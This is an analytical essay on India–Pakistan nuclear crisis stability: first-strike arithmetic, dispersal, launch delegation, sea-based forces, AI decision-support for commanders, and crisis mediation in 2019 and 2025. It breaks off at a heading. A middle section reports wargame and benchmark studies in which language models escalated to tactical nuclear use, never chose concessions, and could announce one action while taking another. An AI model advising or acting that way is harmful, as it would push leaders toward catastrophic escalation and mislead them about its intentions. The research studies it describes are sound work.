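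To disarm Pakistan, India would have to find nearly every launcher. If Pakistan had 50 long-range missiles and India had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 50 would be roughly one in 200. Even at 99% for each missile, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived to hit an Indian city.

India might hope to shoot down the surviving missiles. Its defence research agency has claimed that its layered missile defence has a 99.8% chance of destroying an incoming missile, a figure that Clary and Narang say "strains mathematical credulity". If the true figure were 80% for each missile, India would have about a one in three chance of stopping all five.

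### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A government might still strike first if it feared that the other side was about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

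A simple model shows when fear makes attack look sensible. Let a be the damage a country expects to suffer if it strikes first, b the damage if the other side strikes first, and p the probability that the other side will strike. If neither strikes, there is no damage. Striking first then costs a, while waiting costs b with probability p, or pb on average. Striking looks better when a is less than pb, which means when

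p > a/b

This follows from a more general rule in Schelling's work, which compares the harm of attacking by mistake with the harm of wrongly holding back. In the table, 100 is the damage from being struck first by an intact enemy arsenal. The other numbers are illustrative.

| What a leader believes about striking first | a | b | Strike if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would barely reduce the enemy's retaliation | 95 | 100 | 95% |
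| It would halve the retaliation | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| It would prevent nine-tenths of the retaliation | 10 | 100 | 10% |

A leader who believes a first strike would disarm the enemy will therefore act on much weaker evidence of an attack, even if that belief is wrong. If a screen showed 45 of 50 launchers as located, but half of those were decoys, the leader's threshold for striking would fall even though striking would be almost as dangerous as before. Pakistan's threshold might fall at the same time. If its leaders thought India could destroy their missiles on the ground, waiting would look more dangerous and an Indian attack more likely.

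Schelling found that these fears need not feed on each other without limit. If two calculating players both know the basic odds that the other will attack, either those odds are already high enough to justify striking or both hold back. The fears do spiral when people act out of nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. Each side responds to greater danger by setting its alarm to go off more easily, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives the other side a reason to do the same. Two countries that adjusted their warning software during a crisis could produce this spiral without either wanting war.

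The model gives leaders only two choices, although they can also telephone the other side, disperse their forces or wait for better information. It treats p as a known number, but each side's preparations change it. It counts a as the same loss whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Few leaders would do so, because starting a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened is a much worse mistake than failing to prevent one that was already coming. The model also omits moral restraint, foreign reactions and disagreement within a government. Its thresholds are therefore not predictions, but it is useful for showing which way a belief shifts a decision.

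### Clary and Narang's case

Clary and Narang argue that India is developing options for a counterforce strike on Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons. They begin with a problem in Indian doctrine. India has promised massive retaliation if Pakistan uses a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, but many people doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in response. A small nuclear reply would be more believable, but Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and the next move. Destroying those missiles would seem to solve both problems. It would also free India to use its larger conventional forces to punish Pakistan for militant attacks.

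Part of their evidence comes from statements by former senior Indian officials. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that there was a "potential gray area" over striking first if India were certain that an enemy launch was imminent. He also wrote that Pakistani use of a battlefield nuclear weapon would free India to undertake "a comprehensive first strike". B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once led India's Strategic Forces Command, went further, openly favouring first use against an unpredictable enemy. He added that first use would require surveillance that could track the enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather.

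The rest of the evidence is the equipment India had been acquiring, including more accurate missiles, missile defences, drones and satellites. The resolution of its best satellite images improved from nearly six metres in 2003 to 65 centimetres in 2018. Former officials also told Narang that India could release some of its nuclear weapons within minutes. Clary and Narang acknowledge that most of this equipment has other uses, but think it is more than a country needs if it plans only to retaliate against cities.

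Clary and Narang considered two other explanations. India's weapons scientists might have been building whatever they could, without a strategy, or India might have been bluffing to make Pakistan spend more than it could afford. They find the first less convincing because India has too many other military needs to fund such expensive systems for no purpose, and the second because a bluff that made Pakistan put its weapons on higher alert would endanger India.

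They do not think the strike would work. India might need nearly 100 of the 130 to 140 warheads it had at the time to be confident of destroying Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft after they had dispersed. They also estimate that, at one large air base, a bomb big enough to destroy aircraft scattered around the edge would kill almost 400,000 people.

### The Indian rebuttals

War on the Rocks traces the argument to a March 2017 conference in Washington, where Narang suggested that India might be reconsidering its strategy. The Indian analyst Abhijnan Rej replied that month in *India Is Not Changing Its Policy on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Lewis cites Rej's article when he reports that many Indian experts accuse Clary and Narang of having "misinterpreted" and "cherry-picked" their evidence, but Rej was responding to Narang's remarks two years before the 2019 article. In an article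 for The Diplomat subtitled *Ghost Hunting and a Reality Check*, the analyst Manpreet Sethi argued that India's basic philosophy of nuclear deterrence had not changed.

According to a sceptical reply published by the Stimson Center, India's nuclear hawks are mainly retired military officers. The critics have a fair point, because Menon and Nagal had both left office when they published the most important passages, and their opinions do not amount to a war plan. But both had worked near the top of India's nuclear system, and some in India, including the defence journalist Ajai Shukla, supported Narang's reading.

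Lewis finds Clary and Narang persuasive. He thinks India might try to kill Pakistan's leaders before they could order the missiles dispersed, rather than hunt for the missiles. Sood, writing after the May 2025 conflict, takes the official Indian view that nuclear weapons are for deterring nuclear threats, not for fighting wars. The public evidence shows that influential Indians have found counterforce attractive, but not that any government has adopted it.

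### What has happened since 2019

Both sides of this debate can cite the May 2025 conflict as evidence. Indian conventional missiles struck the Nur Khan air base, close to the offices of the officials who manage Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The strike showed that India could accurately hit fixed targets deep inside Pakistan, but not that it could find a launcher that had moved an hour earlier. There is no public evidence that India tried to hit a mobile launcher.

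Those strikes do weaken one assumption in the 2019 article. Clary and Narang expected India to need nuclear weapons for a disarming strike, partly because a nuclear explosion can make up for not knowing exactly where a target is. With accurate conventional missiles, India could attack some of Pakistan's nuclear forces without breaking its no-first-use pledge. An Indian leader might therefore find such an attack easier to order, but Pakistan would have no reason to find it less alarming, since it would lose the same weapons.

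Pakistani analysts Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025) argue in *India’s Acquisition of Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons in the Third Nuclear Age* that hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons will give India an advantage in a first strike, and that AI is improving India's precision and supplying it with real-time data. Their concern is reasonable for fixed targets such as command posts and storage sites. A mobile launcher must first be found, and a faster missile only cuts a few minutes from the time needed to hit it after that.

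### Is it getting harder to hide?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in International Security, argues more broadly that nuclear weapons are becoming harder to protect. Countries have traditionally protected them by hardening their shelters, hiding them or building many of them. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Better sensors and faster data processing, including AI, are now making weapons harder to hide, and smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets to find.

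Lieber and Press are more cautious about mobile launchers than about silos. They write that finding hidden forces "remains a major challenge", and that countries can still protect their nuclear weapons by how they deploy them. They expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen, with weaker countries struggling to keep small arsenals safe. Most of their examples involve the United States, and India lacks its sensors and budget.

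Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged them in *New Era or New Error?* (2018), an exchange in the same journal. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes another objection, made by optimists who argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. The earlier arithmetic supports the optimists, since few leaders would launch even a nearly perfect strike if it left a 40% chance of losing a city. The arithmetic is less reassuring if a leader already believes the enemy is about to attack.

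In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced countries to remain survivable in the near term, despite AI. They write that the smaller forces that countries such as India, Pakistan and North Korea rely on may become more vulnerable.

Nobody has publicly shown that India can track Pakistan's mobile nuclear launchers. The Indian Army's unexplained 94% accuracy figure concerned guns and missile units near the border. Clary and Narang judged in 2019 that India "almost certainly" could not disarm Pakistan, and were unsure whether it ever could. India has since planned more satellites and adopted AI tools, so their judgement may be out of date. A government that could track the launchers would have good reason to keep that secret, so the lack of public proof cannot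 reassure Pakistan.

### Leaving the garrison early

Pakistan's simplest response is to disperse its weapons sooner. Until then, many launchers and aircraft may be together in a few places, where a small number of strikes could destroy them. Clary and Narang cite an old American study in which spreading bombers around the edge of a base cut losses from a nuclear explosion from 80% to 22%. Moving aircraft to other runways, or launchers into the countryside, would protect them further.

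Early dispersal looks like preparation to fire and gives India a reason to act before all the launchers have left. Weapons on the road are also easier to steal or damage than weapons in a guarded store, and militant groups in Pakistan have attacked military bases. If crews attach warheads before leaving, Pakistan also loses the safeguard of storing its weapons in parts.

Pakistan could instead keep its launchers in tunnels. India would not know how many were inside, and might have to use several warheads on a tunnel that turned out to be empty. But if the tunnel were full, blocking its entrances could trap dozens of launchers at once.

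### Letting officers fire without new orders

Hidden launchers are useless if nobody can order their use. Nagal wrote in 2015 that India might destroy the enemy's leadership and communications to prevent further nuclear orders. Pakistan could defeat such a plan by delegating launch authority to field commanders in advance. It is not known whether Pakistan has secretly arranged to do this.

Delegating launch authority discourages an attack on the leadership only if India knows about it. The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of officers who can fire. If each of 20 officers independently had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%. Their mistakes might not be independent, because jamming or a power failure could cut off many of them at once and convince them that the capital had been destroyed.

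A government can reduce the danger by delegating launch authority only late in a crisis, or by requiring several officers to agree to a launch. But it may wait too long to delegate, and an officer who cannot reach the colleagues whose agreement he needs still cannot launch.

### Building more warheads

Schelling showed that more weapons can make a balance more stable. He imagined a defender who wanted 100 missiles to survive an attack, and an attacker whose missiles each had a 50% chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need just over 200 missiles if the defender started with 200, more than 800 if the defender started with 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender started with 800. A larger force is therefore harder to threaten, and neither side has to panic if it falls slightly behind.

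Building more missiles protects Pakistan's arsenal less well when India can respond by improving its search, since finding one garrison may reveal a dozen missiles at once. More warheads also need more guards, crews and storage sites, each of which adds some risk of accident or theft. India would probably build more in reply, partly with China in mind, and Pakistan can afford an arms race less easily.

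Pakistan has so far expanded its arsenal more slowly than Clary and Narang feared. They cited estimates that it might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025, but Kristensen and Korda put the figure at about 170 in January 2026, up from 140–150 in 2018. India's estimated arsenal grew faster, from 130–140 to about 190. Pakistan's leaders may be less worried about a disarming strike than Pakistani analysts are, or they may lack launchers for more warheads.

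Pakistan has tested the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads and so overwhelm India's missile defences. Such missiles let Pakistan deploy the same number of warheads on fewer launchers, but they also give India more reason to search for each launcher. If a missile carries four warheads, one successful strike before launch could destroy all four.

### Going to sea

If nobody can find a missile submarine, its crew has no need to fire early, and its missiles can threaten cities without having to destroy the enemy's own forces first. Schelling therefore thought that Americans should welcome safe missile submarines on both sides, and even hope that nobody would find a way to detect them. But Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

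India's missile submarines, the first of which completed a patrol in 2018, should make its leaders less afraid of losing their arsenal in a surprise attack. That benefits Pakistan, because India has less reason to rush to use its weapons. But the submarines' short-range K-15 missiles, when fired from Indian waters, can reach Pakistan and not China's large cities, so Pakistan will assume that they are aimed at it.

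Pakistan's planned sea-based weapon, the Babur-3 cruise missile, has a range of only 450 kilometres. It could not reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters, so a submarine carrying it would have to leave the protection of Pakistan's coast and sail towards India's navy. When Clary and Narang wrote, Pakistan had five suitable submarines and planned to buy up to eight more from China. Only some would be at sea in peacetime, each carrying a few nuclear missiles.

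Pakistan would be putting nuclear weapons on the same submarines it needs for conventional war, so they would be ordinary targets for an Indian navy protecting its ships. India could sink one without knowing that it carried nuclear weapons. India would also have a reason to attack Pakistani ports at the start of a conflict, before the submarines still there could leave. A captain who had lost radio contact would face the same problem as an isolated launcher crew. The warheads would already be on board, and the Strategic Plans Division would have no simple way to take them back.

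## Machine advice to commanders

Staffs prepare most decisions in a crisis, though a submarine captain who has lost radio contact may have to decide alone. Officers gather reports, draft options and brief a superior, who decides whether to disperse launchers, strike an air base or wait. India is now buying decision-support systems for this work. The software ranks threats, proposes targets or recommends actions to a human commander.

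### From data to a recommendation

In their study for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer sort these systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, for example on a map of missile units. Predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend a response. Even a descriptive system can push a commander towards escalation through the way it presents information, such as by labelling a photograph "launcher dispersing" rather than "vehicle left garrison, purpose unknown".

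Rankings can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a system scores 12 possible responses to a drone raid and displays the best three: a strike on a radar (81 points), a strike on an air base (79) and a diplomatic protest (78). The order depends on the weights engineers gave to damage, cost and the risk of retaliation, probably long before the crisis. If the scores are accurate only to within five points, the order means very little, but the commander will probably discuss the radar first. He also cannot see the nine responses the software left out.

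This is harder to check in a language model, which has no short list of weights for an engineer to inspect. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that the phrasing of its answers could influence leaders' choices, and that its ease of use may lead operators to overestimate what it can do.

A display of "90% confidence" is useful only if the system is right about nine times in ten when it shows that figure. Engineers can test this for radar signals, where they have thousands of examples, but not for the other government's intentions, because India and Pakistan have had only about half a dozen crises since 2001. Even ten correct predictions out of ten would prove little, since a system that is right only 75% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that software may predict a missile's impact point well, but doubt that it can infer a government's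 resolve from its actions.

The time an officer has to object depends on what the system does if nobody answers. A busy officer or a broken radio link stops the action if the system waits for approval, but lets it go ahead if the system proceeds unless someone objects within two minutes. Even when every action needs approval, an officer who receives 30 recommendations an hour has an average of two minutes for each, including any time spent looking at the original image or telephoning the unit that reported it.

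### What India and Pakistan have disclosed

India's plans are more public than Pakistan's, but it is unclear whether the army has fielded the language model it promised for spring 2026. In October 2026, the AI company Sarvam signed an agreement with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, a defence ministry body that works across the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

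IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) gives the company's account. A separate national security division called Chanakya will build the software, using models such as Sarvam 105B. The ministry's priorities include target acquisition and data fusion, "with human oversight retained on operational decisions". The phrase does not specify what the human will see or how long they will have to object.

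The three services will have access to the same underlying models, so one service can learn from another's projects. But if army and air force staffs consult the same model and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weak confirmation, as it is when two radars feed one classifier. Sarvam's deal is only a memorandum of understanding, and the company has not said that it covers the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons.

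Less is public about Pakistan. Sahar Khan's commentary for APLN reports that the army is investing in AI for surveillance and that the air force's February 2026 exercise paired crewed aircraft with strike drones. Neither development shows whether software recommends actions to Pakistani commanders.

There is no public evidence that AI is part of either country's nuclear launch chain. Khan wrote in March 2026 that AI was "not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia", and both governments have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. That commitment would still allow a government to give its prime minister a briefing written by a language model.

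### Too much trust and too little

An officer can fail by accepting wrong advice, which is automation bias, or by rejecting correct advice. A simple model shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a machine is right with probability r. The officer overrides its wrong answers with probability c and its right answers with probability w, and overriding a wrong answer always produces the right decision. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

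(1 − r)(1 − c) + rw

The table uses a machine that is right 90% of the time. The officers are invented.

| Officer | Overrides wrong answers | Overrides right answers | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Checks well | 50% | 2% | 7% |
| Distrusts the machine | 80% | 30% | 29% |

The officer improves on the machine only if c/w is greater than r/(1 − r). At 90% accuracy, he must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. He can hardly do that without information the machine lacks, such as a call from someone at the scene. This formula counts all errors equally, but wrongly accepting advice to attack a nuclear site is far worse than wrongly rejecting it.

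Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects this kind of trust. They registered their predictions in advance, then gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Some participants had help from a human and others from an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participant's general trust in AI and how the helper was described. The participants were members of the public and not making nuclear decisions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained officers. But the pattern suggests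 that a short introductory course could make officers trust a system more without making them better at spotting its errors.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's driving software, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American army and navy air defences. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes, and recommend changes to training, design and procedures. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats over-reliance as the chief danger when people and machines work together.

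Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the balance between trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little changes over time. During early "hype periods", people think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for mistakes. Later there may be "trust gaps", when the technology has improved but users still doubt it. An Indian or Pakistani staff could go through both with a single system, trusting it too much after a successful exercise and ignoring a correct warning after one embarrassing failure.

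### Language models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

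On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally turning into something more violent, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental.

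The table shows how often each model reached four levels of nuclear escalation. Each model played a national leader 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
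| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne writes in his main text that both times the accident rule had raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum, but some of his footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. The result is still relevant because a briefing for an Indian or Pakistani leader would often contain a deadline, such as a missile's arrival or an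 expected call from Washington.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The game's rules help explain these results. The side that acted more forcefully on a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so restraint tended to lose. Restraint can help a country in a real crisis. In 2019 Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot within days, which would have gained it nothing in Payne's game. His results are better evidence of how models behave when told to win a contest than of what they would advise a government that wanted to avoid war.

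### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models to recommend a decision, which is closer to a staff adviser's job. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. Naming different countries and adding sentences that increased the pressure turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

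In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The next table shows the results. The columns for India and Pakistan combine nuclear threats and nuclear use.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Either, advising India | Either, advising Pakistan | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
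| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 15.2% | 24.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 17.4% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 16.3% | 34.6% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 13.8% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 14.2% | 22.2% | 37% |

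The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons but recommended threatening to use them much more often. All eight chose nuclear options more often for Pakistan than for India, with averages of 19.9% and 11.2%. The scenarios were generic, not specific to an India–Pakistan crisis. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may be appropriate, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models' choices may also reflect Pakistan's reputation in their training data. Indian staff who used one of the models to play Pakistan in a wargame would not know whether its choices reflected Pakistan's actual policy or that reputation.

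Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some prompts. The first said that the country's survival was in danger, and the second raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers differed significantly from those it gave without the added sentences.

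The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who disliked the first recommendation could ask again. If a model had a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, an officer who asked five times would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation. But the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

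The models recommended against cooperating on arms control 74% of the time when advising India and 75% when advising Pakistan, compared with 60% for the United States. These figures may overstate their opposition, because the models could only accept or refuse. In a small follow-up that let them propose something else, they rejected both choices in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

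### How much would carry over?

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games as a leader in Payne's study, but recommended using them in fewer than one in 10,000 answers as an adviser in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a constant 6% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to roughly 64% over a game. But 6% is still hundreds of times the benchmark rate. The role, the rules and the opponent's moves probably account for much of the remaining gap, so neither figure can be treated as a fixed property of the model.

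Neither study measured whether a human would follow the advice. An officer might reject a recommendation to threaten nuclear use immediately, or accept the model's description of the enemy and reach the same conclusion himself. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together. They also call for experts to answer the same scenarios, because the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

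Earlier studies are only a partial substitute. In a 2024 wargame about a US–China crisis, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but the game had no nuclear options. In another 2024 study, most models escalated in games between invented countries. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

The newer results are also going out of date, because developers have replaced the models tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues. Neither study included Sarvam 105B, and a military version with its own instructions and documents could behave differently from the public model. The benchmark was entirely in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese. A staff that worked in Hindi or Urdu would need its own tests, which should include the same crisis with and without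 a deadline.

### From ordinary military AI to nuclear escalation

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI can affect the risk of nuclear war without being part of a nuclear weapon system. They identify several mechanisms, which the table illustrates with invented situations between India and Pakistan.

| Mechanism | How it could work in a crisis |
|---|---|
| The display or wording suggests an alarming conclusion | A summary describes an exercise by Pakistani missile crews as dispersal for war |
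| Officers accept advice that they cannot check | An Indian staff attacks a command post without learning that it also serves nuclear forces |
| Software misjudges intentions | A model treats a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority as preparation for a launch |
| Faster advice creates pressure for faster decisions | A government strikes before its diplomats can find out what happened |
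| Better targeting makes nuclear forces look vulnerable | Pakistan sends its launchers out early, or India feels confident enough to attack them |
| An enemy corrupts the software or its data | A false report of an attack reaches several headquarters at once |

These effects could reinforce one another. If an Indian system made Pakistan's launchers look easy to find, Pakistan might move them sooner. A second system might then classify the movement as preparation to fire, and a third might recommend a strike before India lost track of the launchers. Each officer could approve one step without seeing how the software had shaped the whole sequence.

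How a country stores its warheads and authorises their use can slow this process. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect less risk from hasty decisions in countries that store warheads away from launchers, and they recommend requiring several people to authorise nuclear use. India's Political Council and Pakistan's National Command Authority could both provide such a check, though it would be weaker if every member had read the same machine-written summary.

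Horowitz adds that governments confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI. By this logic, Pakistan has more reason than India to automate warning or retaliation, because it fears losing its smaller land-based force to a first strike.

These arguments all rest on reasoning about mechanisms. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. Nobody has shown that a machine recommendation caused either government to escalate during the fighting of May 2025.

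### Could machine advice slow leaders down?

The same software could make a leader more careful. A staff under pressure tends to settle on one explanation and two or three familiar responses. The software could quickly list other explanations, the evidence for each and what to check next. Horowitz also points out that the known risks of AI might encourage governments to use it cautiously, and that better systems could be safer and more reliable.

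Such a tool would have helped on the morning of 10 May 2025, when reports conflicted about a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority. A useful summary would have listed possible explanations, including a deliberate signal, a routine consultation and real nuclear preparations. It would also have identified evidence that could distinguish them, such as warheads leaving storage. A system that displayed only "nuclear threat: high" would have omitted all of this and given Indian leaders more reason for alarm.

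The benchmark offers some support for giving models more freedom to suggest alternatives. In the follow-up, they rejected the listed options in 40 of 136 responses across all four subjects. Most of their alternatives combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 included a nuclear element. However, the sample was small, and some alternatives involved more force than the model's usual answer.

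Inconsistent answers could also serve as a warning. A system could ask the model the same question five times and display every answer instead of a single recommendation. On the benchmark's escalation prompts, the answers would have differed 57% of the time. A leader who saw three recommendations to wait and two to threaten nuclear use would at least know that the advice was unstable. If all five agreed, the display would have to make clear that the answers came from one model, not five independent advisers.

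Such a design would help with decisions that take hours, such as whether to disperse launchers or retaliate for a strike. It would not help an air-defence crew with 36 seconds to act. Leaders could also ignore the alternatives, or pick one that supported what they already wanted to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore recommend training officers to challenge the software and check its claims against other sources. In a crisis, one of those sources would be the other government, if it answered the telephone and gave a believable explanation.

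## How crises are stopped: mediation, hotlines and agreed limits

At 8:45 on the morning of 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, who did not pick up. Indian officials later said he was busy in meetings. The two officers spoke four hours later, and that afternoon they agreed to stop firing.

Recent crises between India and Pakistan have ended through a mix of military pressure, American phone calls and a result both governments could present at home as a success. AI had no known part in ending them. But ending them took hours or days, and faster targeting could leave less time in the next crisis.

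### 2019: a missile threat and a captured pilot

After Pakistan captured an Indian pilot on 27 February 2019, India reportedly threatened to fire missiles unless Pakistan returned him. Lewis writes in his essay on the crisis that accounts put the number at six, nine or twelve, and that Modi may have been bluffing. Modi later told election crowds that he had been prepared for "a night of murder". Pakistani officials said that their prime minister, Imran Khan, would have responded "three times over", which would mean 18 to 36 missiles on those figures.

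Khan announced the next day that Pakistan would free the pilot, and it handed him over on 1 March. Modi could say that his threat had worked, while Khan could call the release a gesture of peace. Public evidence does not show whether the threat or a desire for peace mattered more. Pakistan gave up little by returning the pilot, because it had already shown that it could shoot down an Indian jet.

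American officials were also passing messages. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons. He said it took American officials a few hours to convince each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war. The story depends on Pompeo's word. If it is accurate, the mediators helped most by correcting a false belief. Neither government could easily have done this itself, because the other would not have trusted it.

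### 2025: eighteen hours from warning to ceasefire

The United States at first kept its distance from the May 2025 conflict. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called it "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Modi to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation" over the weekend. Christopher Clary's Stimson Center paper, citing CNN, attributes the change to intelligence Washington received on the morning of 9 May. India struck the Nur Khan air base about five and a half hours after Vance's call.

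Accounts differ about what the intelligence was. Clary suspects Pakistani missile or nuclear preparations, while McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Americans had indications of an Indian BrahMos launch and feared nuclear escalation. The New York Times linked the alarm to the strike on Nur Khan, but the strike came after Vance's call. The BrahMos explanation is also puzzling, because India had apparently used the missile on 7 May. Pakistani preparations seem the most likely cause, though no official has confirmed this.

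The table combines Clary's and McClafferty's timelines, using Pakistan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9:00 pm | Vance calls Modi |
| 10 May, 7:30 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of its National Command Authority |
| About 8:00 am | Washington announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's director of military operations calls his Indian counterpart and gets no answer |
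| By 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister denies that any Authority meeting is scheduled |
| About 11:00 am | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| About 11:30 am | Pakistan asks again for a military call, through its mission in New Delhi |
| 12:45 pm | The two directors speak |
| 3:00 pm | They agree to stop firing at 4:30 pm |
| 4:55 pm | President Trump announces the ceasefire |
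| 5:30 pm | India announces it, without mentioning the United States |

The report of a National Command Authority meeting may have been a signal to Washington. Clary thinks it could have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, although the call may have come first. *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (Yusuf, 2018) treats this kind of signalling as a built-in danger of mediation, because each rival addresses the mediator and the enemy at once, and those two audiences may understand the same act differently. An announcement meant to bring in the Americans could have convinced India that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons.

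India denies that anyone mediated and says the two militaries arranged the ceasefire after Pakistan asked for one. It also rejected Rubio's statement that the two countries would hold talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", and Trump's claim that he had offered trade concessions. Pakistan publicly thanked Washington.

The two versions overlap more than the dispute over them suggests. Rubio appears to have obtained Pakistan's agreement and passed it to Jaishankar, who reportedly replied that any offer had to come through the military hotline. The two militaries then settled the terms over the hotline. India has insisted since 1972 on dealing with Pakistan bilaterally, but it accepted American help in ending crises in 1990, 1999 and 2001–02. General Chauhan, the former Indian military chief, has since hinted that Pakistan leaked the ceasefire details to Washington, according to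 Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026). However, Rubio had been talking to both sides all morning, so the Americans had little need for a leak.

### Hours of diplomacy, minutes of flight

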